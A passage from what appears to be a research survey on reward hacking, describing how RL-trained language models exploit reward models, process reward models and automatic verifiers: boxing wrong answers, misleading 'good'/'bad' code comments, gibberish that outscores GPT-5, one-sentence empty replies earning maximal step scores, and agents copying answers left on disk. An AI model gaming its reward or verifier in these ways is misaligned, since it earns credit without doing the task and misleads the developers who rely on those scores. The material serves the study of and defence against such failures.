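This result depends a good deal on the search. The 16,000 samples provide little evidence about anything much rarer than one in 5,000, and they would miss the one-in-a-million hack 98% of the time. The adversarial search could find rarer texts, but gradient searches over text are unreliable, as Nasr and colleagues found with language-model defenses. Its objective was also questionable for this purpose, because it maximized reward alone, while the theorem concerns texts that score highly for how improbable they are. A search that accounted for both might have found a less extreme text that was far more probable.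 Tramèr and colleagues broke several image defenses by correcting this kind of mismatch between what an attack maximizes and what it is meant to show.

Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts of this length, that they can't rule out heavier tails, and that better optimization might find them. The worked example would still hold if the tails were light. A reward with a maximum has no heavy tail, and a hack worth 1 point still took over in that example at $\beta = 0.05$.

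### Flaws that training finds quickly

Many flaws are far more common than one in a million. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. They used GRPO with 8 samples per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.04. Five passes over 649 prompts produced about 26,000 responses, a quarter of the number in the worked example.

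Their simplest reward checked only whether the model had refused. On a dangerous question, refusing earned +3 and answering −3. On a harmless one, answering earned +1.5 and refusing −1.5. Nothing checked the content of an answer, so an irrelevant reply to a harmless question scored as well as a helpful one. With 234 dangerous and 415 harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would also average +0.12, while one that answered everything would average −0.12. A second reward added points for words shared with a reference answer, and a third added points for naming things that are in the image. A larger model then judged how many of the trained policy's responses were hacks:

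| Reward | 2B model | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Plus words from a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Plus words for things in the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

No special search was needed, because the models could already easily produce refusals and vague answers. About 12% of the examples in their earlier supervised training were dangerous questions with a short refusal as the target answer. If a policy refuses one time in ten, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one refusal that GRPO can compare with the other responses. The third row shows how an extra check can create a new way to exploit the reward. A response can earn the additional points by listing objects, whether or not it uses them to answer.

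These rates include failures the models had before reinforcement learning, and depend on one judge. But the judge also compared each response with one from the starting model. Under the refusal-only reward, the 2B model's responses got worse by about 1 point out of 10 on average while their proxy reward rose.

The same study shows how much the hacking rate depends on the training algorithm when the flaw is obvious. Yao and colleagues set up a reward that gave +5 for one exact sentence of refusal, +1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for length. The +1 made the hack easier to find because near misses were also rewarded. Using this same reward, they trained models with three algorithms. After GRPO, 48–53% of responses were hacks, depending on the model's size. After RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each response with the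 average of the others in its group, 67–68% were. After DAPO, the rate was 67.2% for the smallest model and 45.5% for the 8B one.

Hacking took over even faster in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), where GRPO needed only 320 responses. The policy was already hacking in 56.2% of responses when the run began, and that share rose to 97.8% while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

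For starting rates between these cases and the one-in-a-million hack, it is hard to predict when hacking will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, and noted the step at which half of all responses were hacks. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that step. Hacking took over sooner with more samples per prompt, as the exploration argument predicts, and also when easy problems came first. The timing also varied by chance between runs of the same recipe. Predictions of the typical takeover step in five runs, based on five earlier runs, were off by 23.5% on average. The type of flaw matters too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted various biases in a scorer and found that hacking began at very different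 times for each.

A run that stops early may therefore end just before hacking becomes common. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked how often the policy hacked and used a probe to measure how far it had already learned what the proxy rewards. On average, the probe score crossed its warning level near step 124, and hacking reached a sustained 25% of responses near step 164. Among checkpoints that still hacked rarely, those with higher probe scores went on to hack more, and sooner.

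## Reward models that ordinary training barely hacked and a targeted search broke

Anyone with a copy of a reward model can search it for flaws directly, without waiting for a training run to find them. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and their searches found far more failures than ordinary training did. But the strongest searches also changed what the policy was rewarded for or what it could write, which limits what the comparison can show about mild training.

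### Fixed rewordings

RewardBench, a standard benchmark, gives a reward model a prompt with a better and a worse response and counts how often the better one scores higher. Random guessing would get 50%, and the best models get about 95%. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered these examples in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, usually by applying the same change to both responses. They tested ten open models and GPT-4o. The table shows accuracy before and after some of the changes for GPT-4o and for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading open reward model. The starting accuracy varies because some changes apply only to code, mathematics or conversation.

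| Change | Skywork 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the text | 79% → 77% | 88% → 87% |
| Paraphrase | 83% → 68% | 85% → 79% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 83% → 63% | 85% → 76% |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 91% → 71% | 79% → 59% |
| Misleading comments in code | 80% → 39% | 99% → 69% |
| The other response's code pasted at the end | 80% → 49% | 99% → 45% |

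The misleading comments were the word "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one. They pushed eight of the ten open models below 50%, one of them to 10%. The pasted code also didn't change what the programs did, because it came after the line where each program returns its result.

A policy in training could exploit only some of these weaknesses. It writes only the response, so it cannot change the prompt. It also gains nothing from a change that lowers the scores of both responses, even if their order flips. The mathematics result is more worrying, because a policy trained against such a reward model could raise its score by putting wrong answers in boxes. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct answer appears in a typeset box and every wrong one under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the scores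 of the correct responses fell and those of the wrong ones rose.

Wu and colleagues did not aim any of the 28 changes at a particular model, and some of the changes improved accuracy. Adding empty phrases such as "and true is true" to the text raised one reward model's accuracy from 71% to 83%. An attacker would drop a change like that and keep the harmful ones, so Wu and colleagues expect changes learned for a specific model to do more damage. Their benchmark also shows that ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that did best on the original examples was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 changes.

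### Editing a bad answer until it wins

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited rejected responses and kept the edits that raised the reward model's score. They started with 100 prompts, each with one preferred and three rejected responses, and left out any prompt where a reward model in their study already got the order wrong. At each step, the search tried 256 edited versions of a rejected response and kept the 16 highest-scoring. It stopped when an edited version outscored the preferred response or after 512 steps, so it could try up to about 131,000 versions of each response.

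The table gives the results for a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B, without any special defense. The averages count each failure as 512 steps.

| Kind of edit | Uses the model's gradients | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, and deleted, repeated or swapped words | No | 93.3% | 98 |
| Token swaps picked with the help of gradients | Yes | 95.3% | 94 |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by a language model | No | 99.3% | 49 |

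The best search did not use gradients, which fits what Nasr and colleagues found with attacks on language models. A developer who had tried only the gradient method would have underestimated how few edits were enough. Tamber and colleagues also report that smaller budgets made the models look more robust than they were. One fixed change, inserting a random, unrelated sentence into a preferred response, raised its score only 2.3% of the time.

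Like ordinary training, this search aimed to raise the score, with no added reward for bad answers. But it started from a bad answer, and the success rate is based on the assumption that this answer was still the worse of the two after dozens of edits. That was probably true of most of the garbled texts, but not necessarily all. In one published example, the word swaps turned part of a harmful answer into a warning that such content is not allowed, so there was some reason for the score to rise.

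Tamber and colleagues also ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty against undefended reward models of this kind, and the policy improved. After training with an 8-billion-parameter reward model at a KL coefficient of 0.01, a judge model preferred the trained policy's answers in 55.5% of comparisons and the starting model's in 39.2%. The edit search used the smaller reward model, so the two results are for different scorers, though both were trained with the same recipe. A developer who looked only at the improved policy would have had little reason to suspect that typos could make a rejected answer outscore the chosen one.

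In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang search without editing. They use the reward model's own scores to steer a language model, as it writes, towards responses that the reward model misjudges. Another approach is to train a policy to find such responses.

### A policy that looks for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write responses that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second reward model scores badly. They wanted such responses as training data for sturdier reward models. The second model stands in for a judge of quality. If $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's, the policy's reward is

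$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that any response below the threshold is worth less than any response above it. The weight $\lambda$ was 8, 10 or 12, so the policy gained far more by lowering the second score than by raising the first.

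The example below uses invented scores, with $\lambda = 10$, $C = 25$ and a threshold of 0.

| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Reward in ordinary training | Reward in the targeted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −18 |
| Nonsense that fools only the target | 1.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Nonsense that fools neither | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −27 |

Ordinary training prefers the good answer, while the targeted search strongly prefers the nonsense that fools the target.

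The first experiment copied the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. Two smaller proxies, the target and the second model, learned from the same data in a different order. An attack met the standard criterion if it produced two responses that the target and the gold model ranked in opposite ways. Two similar responses can meet this criterion by chance, so Bukharin and colleagues added a strict one, which required a response that the target scored above the starting model's average and that the gold model scored at least 1.96 standard deviations below it.

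For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy on the target's score alone. Its quality peaked after 50 steps, but they trained it for 150, expecting the extra steps to cause reward hacking. On 128 test prompts, this overtrained policy produced a successful attack 7.6% of the time by the standard criterion and 1.3% by the strict one. The targeted policy reached 100% by both. They found that many of the overtrained policy's responses were still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting.

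They then attacked three leading reward models and had four people judge 50 response pairs per method, without telling them which method produced each pair. The first three columns of results below show these people's judgments, and the last two show two language models' verdicts on the targeted policy. "Synonym swaps" is an older attack that replaces single words.

| Target | Synonym swaps | Overtrained policy | Targeted policy | Targeted, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Targeted, judged by Llama 405B |
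|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340B Nemotron model overrated text without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other reward models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

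The overtrained policy's success rate of 18–24% probably overstates how much it had hacked the reward models. Swapping synonyms, which barely changes a response, succeeded about as often on two of the three models, with a margin of error of five or six percentage points. People and reward models often disagree about two answers of similar quality, and the human test used only the standard criterion. In the first experiment, synonym swaps succeeded 18.8% of the time by that criterion and never by the strict one.

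The last column shows the danger of relying on one automatic judge. People judged that 83% of the attacks on the 70B Nemotron model had worked, but Llama 405B agreed on only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool judge models too. A developer who used Llama 405B as the gold measure would have concluded that the reward model was fairly robust.

The second reward model limits the search in a similar way. If it overrates the same bad response as the target, the policy gets no reward for writing that response, and the search misses it. This matters most in the first experiment, where the two reward models shared all their training data. The search found many flaws there, but only ones that training on the same data in a different order was enough to remove.

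### How much of the gap comes from the objective

The rise from 7.6% to 100% resembles the results of Athalye and colleagues, but they mostly repaired the search and kept the goal the same. Bukharin and colleagues changed the goal by rewarding the policy for low quality as well as for a high score, whereas ordinary training neither rewards nor penalizes low quality. They also took the most promising of four attempts for each test prompt.

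Their tests of the method with parts removed give a rough idea of which parts mattered. These figures use the strict criterion on training prompts, where the overtrained policy succeeded 2.9% of the time and the full method 92.9%. Without the step that filters the attempts, success fell to 73.3%. When the two reward models had equal weight, it fell to 16.4%, presumably because the policy could then earn reward from good answers that both models scored highly, but not equally. Without the threshold, it fell to zero. Lowering the second score was then worth about ten times as much as raising the target's, so the policy gained little reward by fooling the target.

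Most of the gap therefore comes from the extra weight on low quality, and some comes from selection among attempts. Computing power explains little of it, since training the targeted policy took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, roughly the same as an ordinary run.

Whether that undermines the result depends on what a developer wants to know. The targeted search is the better test of how exploitable the reward model is. The score in ordinary training is not a consistent loss for exploitability, in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because a policy can also raise it by doing good work. The 7.6% is a valid lower bound on the failures that exist, but a poor one, since it is far below the 100% from the targeted search.

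The targeted search is much weaker evidence about whether a longer or less restrained training run would start to hack. The run with three times the best number of steps had passed its peak in quality but still wrote mostly decent answers. To succeed, an attack only had to beat the average score of the starting model's responses. An improved policy may have honest answers that score well above that average, and switching to such an attack would then lower its reward. In the invented example, the nonsense scores 1.5 and the good answer 2.0, so ordinary training would move away from the nonsense however long it ran.

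To threaten an ordinary run, a hack has to outscore the best honest work. Bukharin and colleagues' criteria do not test for that.

### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, found hacks that do. They trained the policy with ordinary GRPO, and its only reward was the reward model's score, with no reward from a second model for writing badly. They changed the usual set-up by leaving out the KL penalty and scrambling the policy's output before the reward model scored it.

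Language models write in tokens, which are numbered words or parts of words. Zhang and colleagues put a fixed table between the policy and the reward model that replaced each token with another. In one version, the table was a random shuffle of the vocabulary. In the other, it took token numbers from a different model's vocabulary and gave them the meanings they had in the reward model's vocabulary. In both versions, a fluent sentence from the policy reached the reward model as nonsense. The policy could in principle have learned to write tokens that the table would turn into a good answer, but it started far from doing so.

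They tested the result on 100 prompts, with eight responses to each, and counted how many of the 800 responses scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The Llama-based reward model in the table had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Text that the reward model scored | Llama-based: mean score | Llama-based: above GPT-5 | Qwen-based: mean score | Qwen-based: above GPT-5 |
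|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random text | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained policy, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained policy, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The policy with the shuffled vocabulary responded with programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", repeated many times among fragments of several languages. The Llama-based reward model scored this response +43.75 and GPT-5's story +30.63.

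Random text scored poorly, so the reward model doesn't simply give high scores to nonsense. Shuffling the vocabulary was not enough to produce high scores either. Before training, the scrambled responses averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and only 9 of the 800 outscored GPT-5. But scores varied between responses, which is enough for GRPO to start raising them, and by the end of training all 800 outscored GPT-5.

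Kwa and colleagues relied partly on random strings of tokens to judge how extreme a reward model's errors can get. On the models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, a sample of random text would not have revealed that scores more than twice as high as GPT-5's were possible.

The weakness also depended on length. Zhang and colleagues took finished responses from the policy with mismatched vocabularies, cut them off at various points and had the Llama-based model score the pieces. The shortest pieces scored below zero. Pieces of 1,792 tokens averaged only about +7, far below GPT-5's answers, but at the full 2,048 tokens the average jumped to more than +30. Anyone who checked only the first 1,792 tokens of these responses would have missed the weakness.

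Short gibberish might still score well. The policy had been rewarded only for complete responses, so it had no reason to make the beginnings score well. A policy trained with a limit of 1,000 tokens might have found other patterns that work at that length, but Zhang and colleagues did not report training one. The result does show that a cap on response length can hide a flaw, just as a cap on training steps can.

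### Would an ordinary run get there?

Zhang and colleagues kept the optimizer and objective of ordinary training but changed the region that the policy explored. A policy normally starts out writing fluent answers, and GRPO reinforces the better ones. After the scrambling, every response the reward model scored was at first some kind of nonsense, so GRPO could only reinforce some kinds of nonsense over others. This removes the confusion about objectives, because the score alone led the policy to the hack. It also removes the easily found honest answers, which a policy in ordinary training could go on exploring indefinitely.

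Zhang and colleagues did not report a GRPO run with the same settings and no scrambling. If such a run had ended in fluent, useful text, it would have been a clear case of training failing to exploit an enormous flaw. If it had also drifted into gibberish, the scrambling would have been a shortcut to a flaw that ordinary training exploits anyway. The second outcome is more plausible here than in most real runs because there was no KL penalty.

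The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a rough idea of how much the penalty would have to do. The gibberish beats GPT-5's average on the Llama-based model by 26.3 points. At a KL coefficient of $\beta$, the penalty therefore allows the odds of the gibberish, compared with an answer of GPT-5's quality, to grow by a factor of

$$e^{26.3/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, this is $e^{657}$. Over a response of 2,048 tokens, the exponent is only $657/2048$, or about 0.32, per token. For the gibberish to become as common as good answers, the starting model would have to give each of its tokens a probability of about 73% on average. Repetitive text can come close to that once the repetition is under way, but a jumble of languages and programming terms probably can't. The penalty would therefore most likely prevent this hack, and a low hacking rate would correctly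 describe the training run.

At $\beta = 0.001$, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, the allowance is 12.8 per token, and an average probability of one in 380,000 would be enough. Much gibberish may meet that condition. GRPO rescales its rewards, and different reward models use different units, so neither figure is a prediction for a real run. But with a coefficient that small, the best policy could well write nonsense. An ordinary run stays away from that policy because it almost never produces a first piece of nonsense for GRPO to reinforce.

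## Process reward models: a failed gradient attack and a successful training run

Targeted searches found far more flaws in ordinary reward models than training did. With process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response, training can be the more effective way to find flaws. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these scorers with fixed edits, gradient-optimized tokens and reinforcement learning. The scorers were Skywork-o1-Open-PRM with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (Skywork-1.5B and Skywork-7B) and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen-7B). The gradient attack failed against Qwen-7B, but a short training run produced a policy that earned the maximum reward from the same scorer without solving any problems.

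### From step scores to one reward

A process reward model reads the question and the solution up to step $i$, and gives that step a score $r_i$. It doesn't see any later steps. Training needs one number per solution, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the scores. Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for the Skywork models, which estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the lowest score for Qwen-7B, which looks for the first mistake:

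$$R_{\text{Skywork}} = r_n, \qquad R_{\text{Qwen}} = \min_i r_i$$

A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 gets 0.7 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

Qwen-7B's developers, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), give some support for this choice in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They found that the last score worked best for scorers trained on estimated chances of success, while the product or the minimum suited scorers trained on judgments of each step. They used the product for Qwen-7B in their main tests.

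The rule for combining step scores can change which solution is chosen even if the scores stay the same. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) used Qwen-7B's scores to pick the best of 32 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, once by their product and once by their geometric mean. The two rules picked different solutions for 216 problems, although the number of correct answers was almost the same (372 and 369). An attack on a process reward model therefore targets both the model and the rule.

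### Fixed edits

For the first test, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o alter solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of worked problems in which people have marked the errors. Some edits changed only the wording, and a good scorer should ignore them. Others made the solution no longer match the question or added a false assumption, and these should lower the score a lot. The table shows the average change in score for six of the eight kinds of edit.

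| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these scorers detect fluent writing but do not verify reasoning. This conclusion fits Skywork-7B better than Qwen-7B, whose scores responded strongly to changed numbers and false assumptions. They also write that Skywork-7B reliably penalizes an unrelated question while Qwen-7B mostly misses it, but Qwen-7B's score drops more on average.

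### The token attack

The second test added $k$ tokens, written $e$, to solutions that contained a mistake, and used gradients to look for the tokens that raised the reward most:

$$\max_{e}\; \bar{R}(e) - \lambda\, \Omega(e)$$

Here $\bar{R}(e)$ is the average reward of the flawed solutions with the tokens added. Because a gradient-based search can't move smoothly from one token to another, it starts with a mixture of all possible tokens at each position. The penalty $\Omega$ measures how mixed each position is, and its weight $\lambda$ grows during the search until each position settles on one token.

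Tiwari and colleagues put the tokens at the end of the solution when they attacked the Skywork models. That would have been pointless against Qwen-7B, because text added after a mistake can't change the score the mistake has already received, so they put the tokens between the question and the solution instead. They optimized each set of tokens on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, and then tested it on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2025.

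| Scorer | Problems | No tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 2024 | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-1.5B | 2025 | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 2024 | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork-7B | 2025 | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 2024 | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Qwen-7B | 2025 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

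The attack clearly worked on Skywork-1.5B. The winning tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", and they raised the scores of new flawed solutions almost as much as those of the original eight. Skywork-7B's reward barely changed, and Qwen-7B's fell. Tiwari and colleagues write that Qwen-7B "resists optimization entirely" and suggest that the minimum rule prevents inflation because raising one step's score lowers others.

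With only eight solutions per set and one random seed, small differences in the table mean little. Before any attack, Qwen-7B's average was 0.658 on one set of flawed solutions and 0.287 on the other.

### The training runs

For the third test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the AIME 2024 problems. They ran GRPO with the process reward as the only reward, once using Skywork-1.5B and once using Qwen-7B.

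Against Qwen-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward is the lowest score given to any step, and this answer has only one step, which gets a top score because it contains no mistake.

The minimum rule favours short answers even before a policy finds this sentence. If each step has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, a ten-step solution has only a 35% chance of passing every step, compared with 90% for a one-step answer. Training could therefore approach the hack gradually, by reinforcing shorter and emptier answers.

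A KL penalty also restrains such a short hack less than it would restrain 2,048 tokens of gibberish. With a KL coefficient of 0.04 and a reward gain of 0.8, the best policy would hack almost every time, even if the starting policy wrote this sentence and stopped in only one of a million responses.

Qwen-7B is good at finding errors, the task it was built for. Zhang and colleagues reported that it averaged 73.5 out of 100 at finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions, compared with 42.1 for Skywork-7B. But this skill doesn't help against a response that makes no claims, because there are no errors to find.

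Against Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, rephrased them without changing the mathematics, and scored them again:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
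| Starting policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |

Training had raised the reward by $0.641 - 0.246 = 0.395$. Rephrasing removed $0.641 - 0.472 = 0.169$ of that, so the share they attribute to style is

$$\frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The other 57% includes the effect of any habit that survives rephrasing, such as adding more steps, so it does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. The calculation also assumes that rephrasing the starting policy's solutions would not have lowered their scores. Skywork-7B's average change of −0.02 in the fixed-edit test makes that plausible, but Skywork-1.5B may behave differently.

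The problem set probably made honest improvement look less likely than it usually is. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% means about one correct answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model related to the policy, solved only about 13% of them. Hacking tends to spread faster where honest success is rare, so a capable policy might have hacked later or less on easier problems.

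### Did the gradient attack stall?

The training run in the same study optimized Qwen-7B's reward to the maximum, so the claim that Qwen-7B resists optimization is wrong if taken literally. Tiwari and colleagues did not present the scorer as safe, and they recommend testing scorers with reinforcement learning before using them. But a reader who saw only the token attack could have made the same mistake as the designers of image defenses who trusted a failed gradient attack.

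The results for Qwen-7B suggest a weak search. Going from 1 token to 50 gave no gain, and with 100 tokens the reward was still far below its value with none. In image tests, an attack that does no better when it has more room is one of the five warning signs. The sign does not strictly apply here, since an attacker who must insert 50 tokens can't choose to insert none. But harmless extra words are easy to find, since longer wording in the fixed edits changed Qwen-7B's score by only −0.01 on average. Fifty tokens of polite introduction would probably have scored close to 0.658, so the search seems to have missed much better options than the one it returned.

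The minimum rule may explain why it got stuck. The gradient of a minimum is the gradient of the lowest score alone:

$$\nabla_e \min_i r_i = \nabla_e\, r_w, \qquad w = \arg\min_i r_i$$

Suppose that three steps score 0.20, 0.25 and 0.90, and that a change to the tokens raises the first score by 0.10 and lowers the second by 0.10. The gradient reflects only the first step's improvement, but the minimum falls to 0.15. Smaller changes would stop raising the minimum near 0.225, where the two scores meet. This matches Tiwari and colleagues' explanation, but it only describes a difficulty for the optimizer. Tokens that would raise both scores might still exist.

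An attacker could get around this by using a smooth substitute for the minimum when computing the gradient, much as BPDA replaces rounding. One such function is $-T \log \sum_i e^{-r_i/T}$, whose slope with respect to step $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}$$

With $T = 0.1$, the slopes for the three steps are 0.62, 0.38 and less than 0.001, so both low scores affect the attack.

The minimum rule can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also did little against Skywork-7B, which uses the last step's score. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the model's size. But they never trained a policy against it, so we don't know whether it would have held up better than Qwen-7B did.

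A stronger objection is that the two searches against Qwen-7B could make different changes. The token attack had to leave the flawed solution in place, so it could succeed only by raising the score of a solution with a real mistake, which a good scorer should not allow. The training run could replace the solution entirely. It succeeded using only the scorer's outputs, which resembles another warning sign, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, but that sign assumes that both attacks may make the same changes.

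*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) is a closer comparison. Shihab and Afrin searched without gradients for edits to correct solutions that made the final answer wrong but increased Qwen-7B's reward. In a run over 120 solutions to school-level problems, they found 44 such edits when the reward was the average of the step scores and only one when it was the minimum. Most of the successful edits added harmless "verification" steps, which raise an average but can't raise a minimum when they come after the existing steps. On harder problems, they found 19 successful edits with the minimum, but the largest gain was only 0.020, compared with 0.232 for the average.

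The minimum rule seems to block one easy way of raising the reward, and part of Qwen-7B's resistance to the token attack may be real. Shihab and Afrin tried only 45 edits per solution, all from a few fixed types, and warn that their result does not show immunity. For the one-token attack on Qwen-7B, testing every possible token is feasible. The model's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so trying each one on all eight solutions would take about 1.2 million scorings.

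### The same hack in other training runs

Other teams have trained policies on something close to the minimum step score, and their runs often ended in nearly empty answers too. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a weighted sum of the step scores, with the formula above giving the worst step the most weight. Training collapsed at step 25 with a plain sum but stayed stable for more than 200 steps with the weighted one, and the policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. Hacking set in at step 270. In the worst cases, policies replied "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. A developer who had stopped at step 200 would have had a better policy and seen no sign of the hack.

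Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to scorers seeing only the text so far, which can't show that nothing will follow an empty opening. That is unlikely to be the only cause, because judges that see the complete response can make the same mistake. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which a language model compared each answer with a reference solution. The policy ended up writing openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge kept rewarding them. Scorers that write out their own assessment can also fail. In *ScalePRM* (2025), process reward models of this kind gave a reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps when nothing checked the format of the answers. An outcome reward model, which judges only the whole response, seemed fine until about step 400 and then collapsed.

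How soon a hack appears also depends on the policy. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used Cheng and colleagues' method to train three policies against each of two scorers. One scorer was trained on human labels for each step, and the other was trained without labels, using a language model's estimates of where the errors were. Each run had a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a planned length of 532 iterations, or about 272,000 responses.

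| Policy | Scorer trained with labels | Scorer trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked around iteration 30 | Hacked around iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked before iteration 50 | No hacking seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred iterations | No hacking seen |

The policies learned to give empty or nearly empty replies when trained against the scorer that had been trained with labels. A run of 100 iterations with the smallest policy would have appeared free of reward hacking, although the same scorer failed within 50 iterations against a larger policy.

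The scorer trained without labels did better, and the hack found against it was milder. Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop, which scored between 0.94 and 0.99. The two mathematics policies did not do this in any of their runs. Training only those two would have shown no hacking, even though the scorer gives almost full marks to an unfinished answer.

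## Automatic tests and agent tasks: observed hacking rates and deliberate searches for exploits

Many training runs on code and mathematics use a program, rather than a learned scorer, to check answers or run tests, as DeepSeek did for its reasoning tasks. Such a program checks only what its author thought to check. For example, if a test suite tries a sorting function on three lists, a function that stores the three right answers will pass.

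An agent, a model that runs commands and edits files, has more options. It may be able to read the tests, find the answers on disk, or change the program that scores its work, usually called the verifier. Verifiers rarely have gradients to follow, so people look for their flaws by trial and error, or have agents do it.

### Unprompted rate, elicited rate and existence

Suppose an agent has to calculate a total from a large log, and someone has left the answer in a nearby folder. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the agent copies the answer 5 times, an unprompted rate of 0.5%. When instructed to look for shortcuts, it copies the answer in 60 of 100 runs, an elicited rate of 60%. The exploit would exist even if both rates were zero. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) similarly distinguishes an exploit, which is a way past the verifier, from a successful reward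 hack, which is a run that earns the reward that way without doing the task.

Audits that search for exploits usually report the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. That share is a lower bound on the share of tasks that can be exploited, just as an attack's success rate on an image classifier is a lower bound on the share of images on which the classifier can be fooled.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

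*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models hacked rewards without being prompted to. The tasks come in four families: building a data pipeline, investigating logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing damaged records. Each family has six steps. The agent gets a command line, Python, file access and 15 minutes, and its instructions do not mention cheating or oversight.

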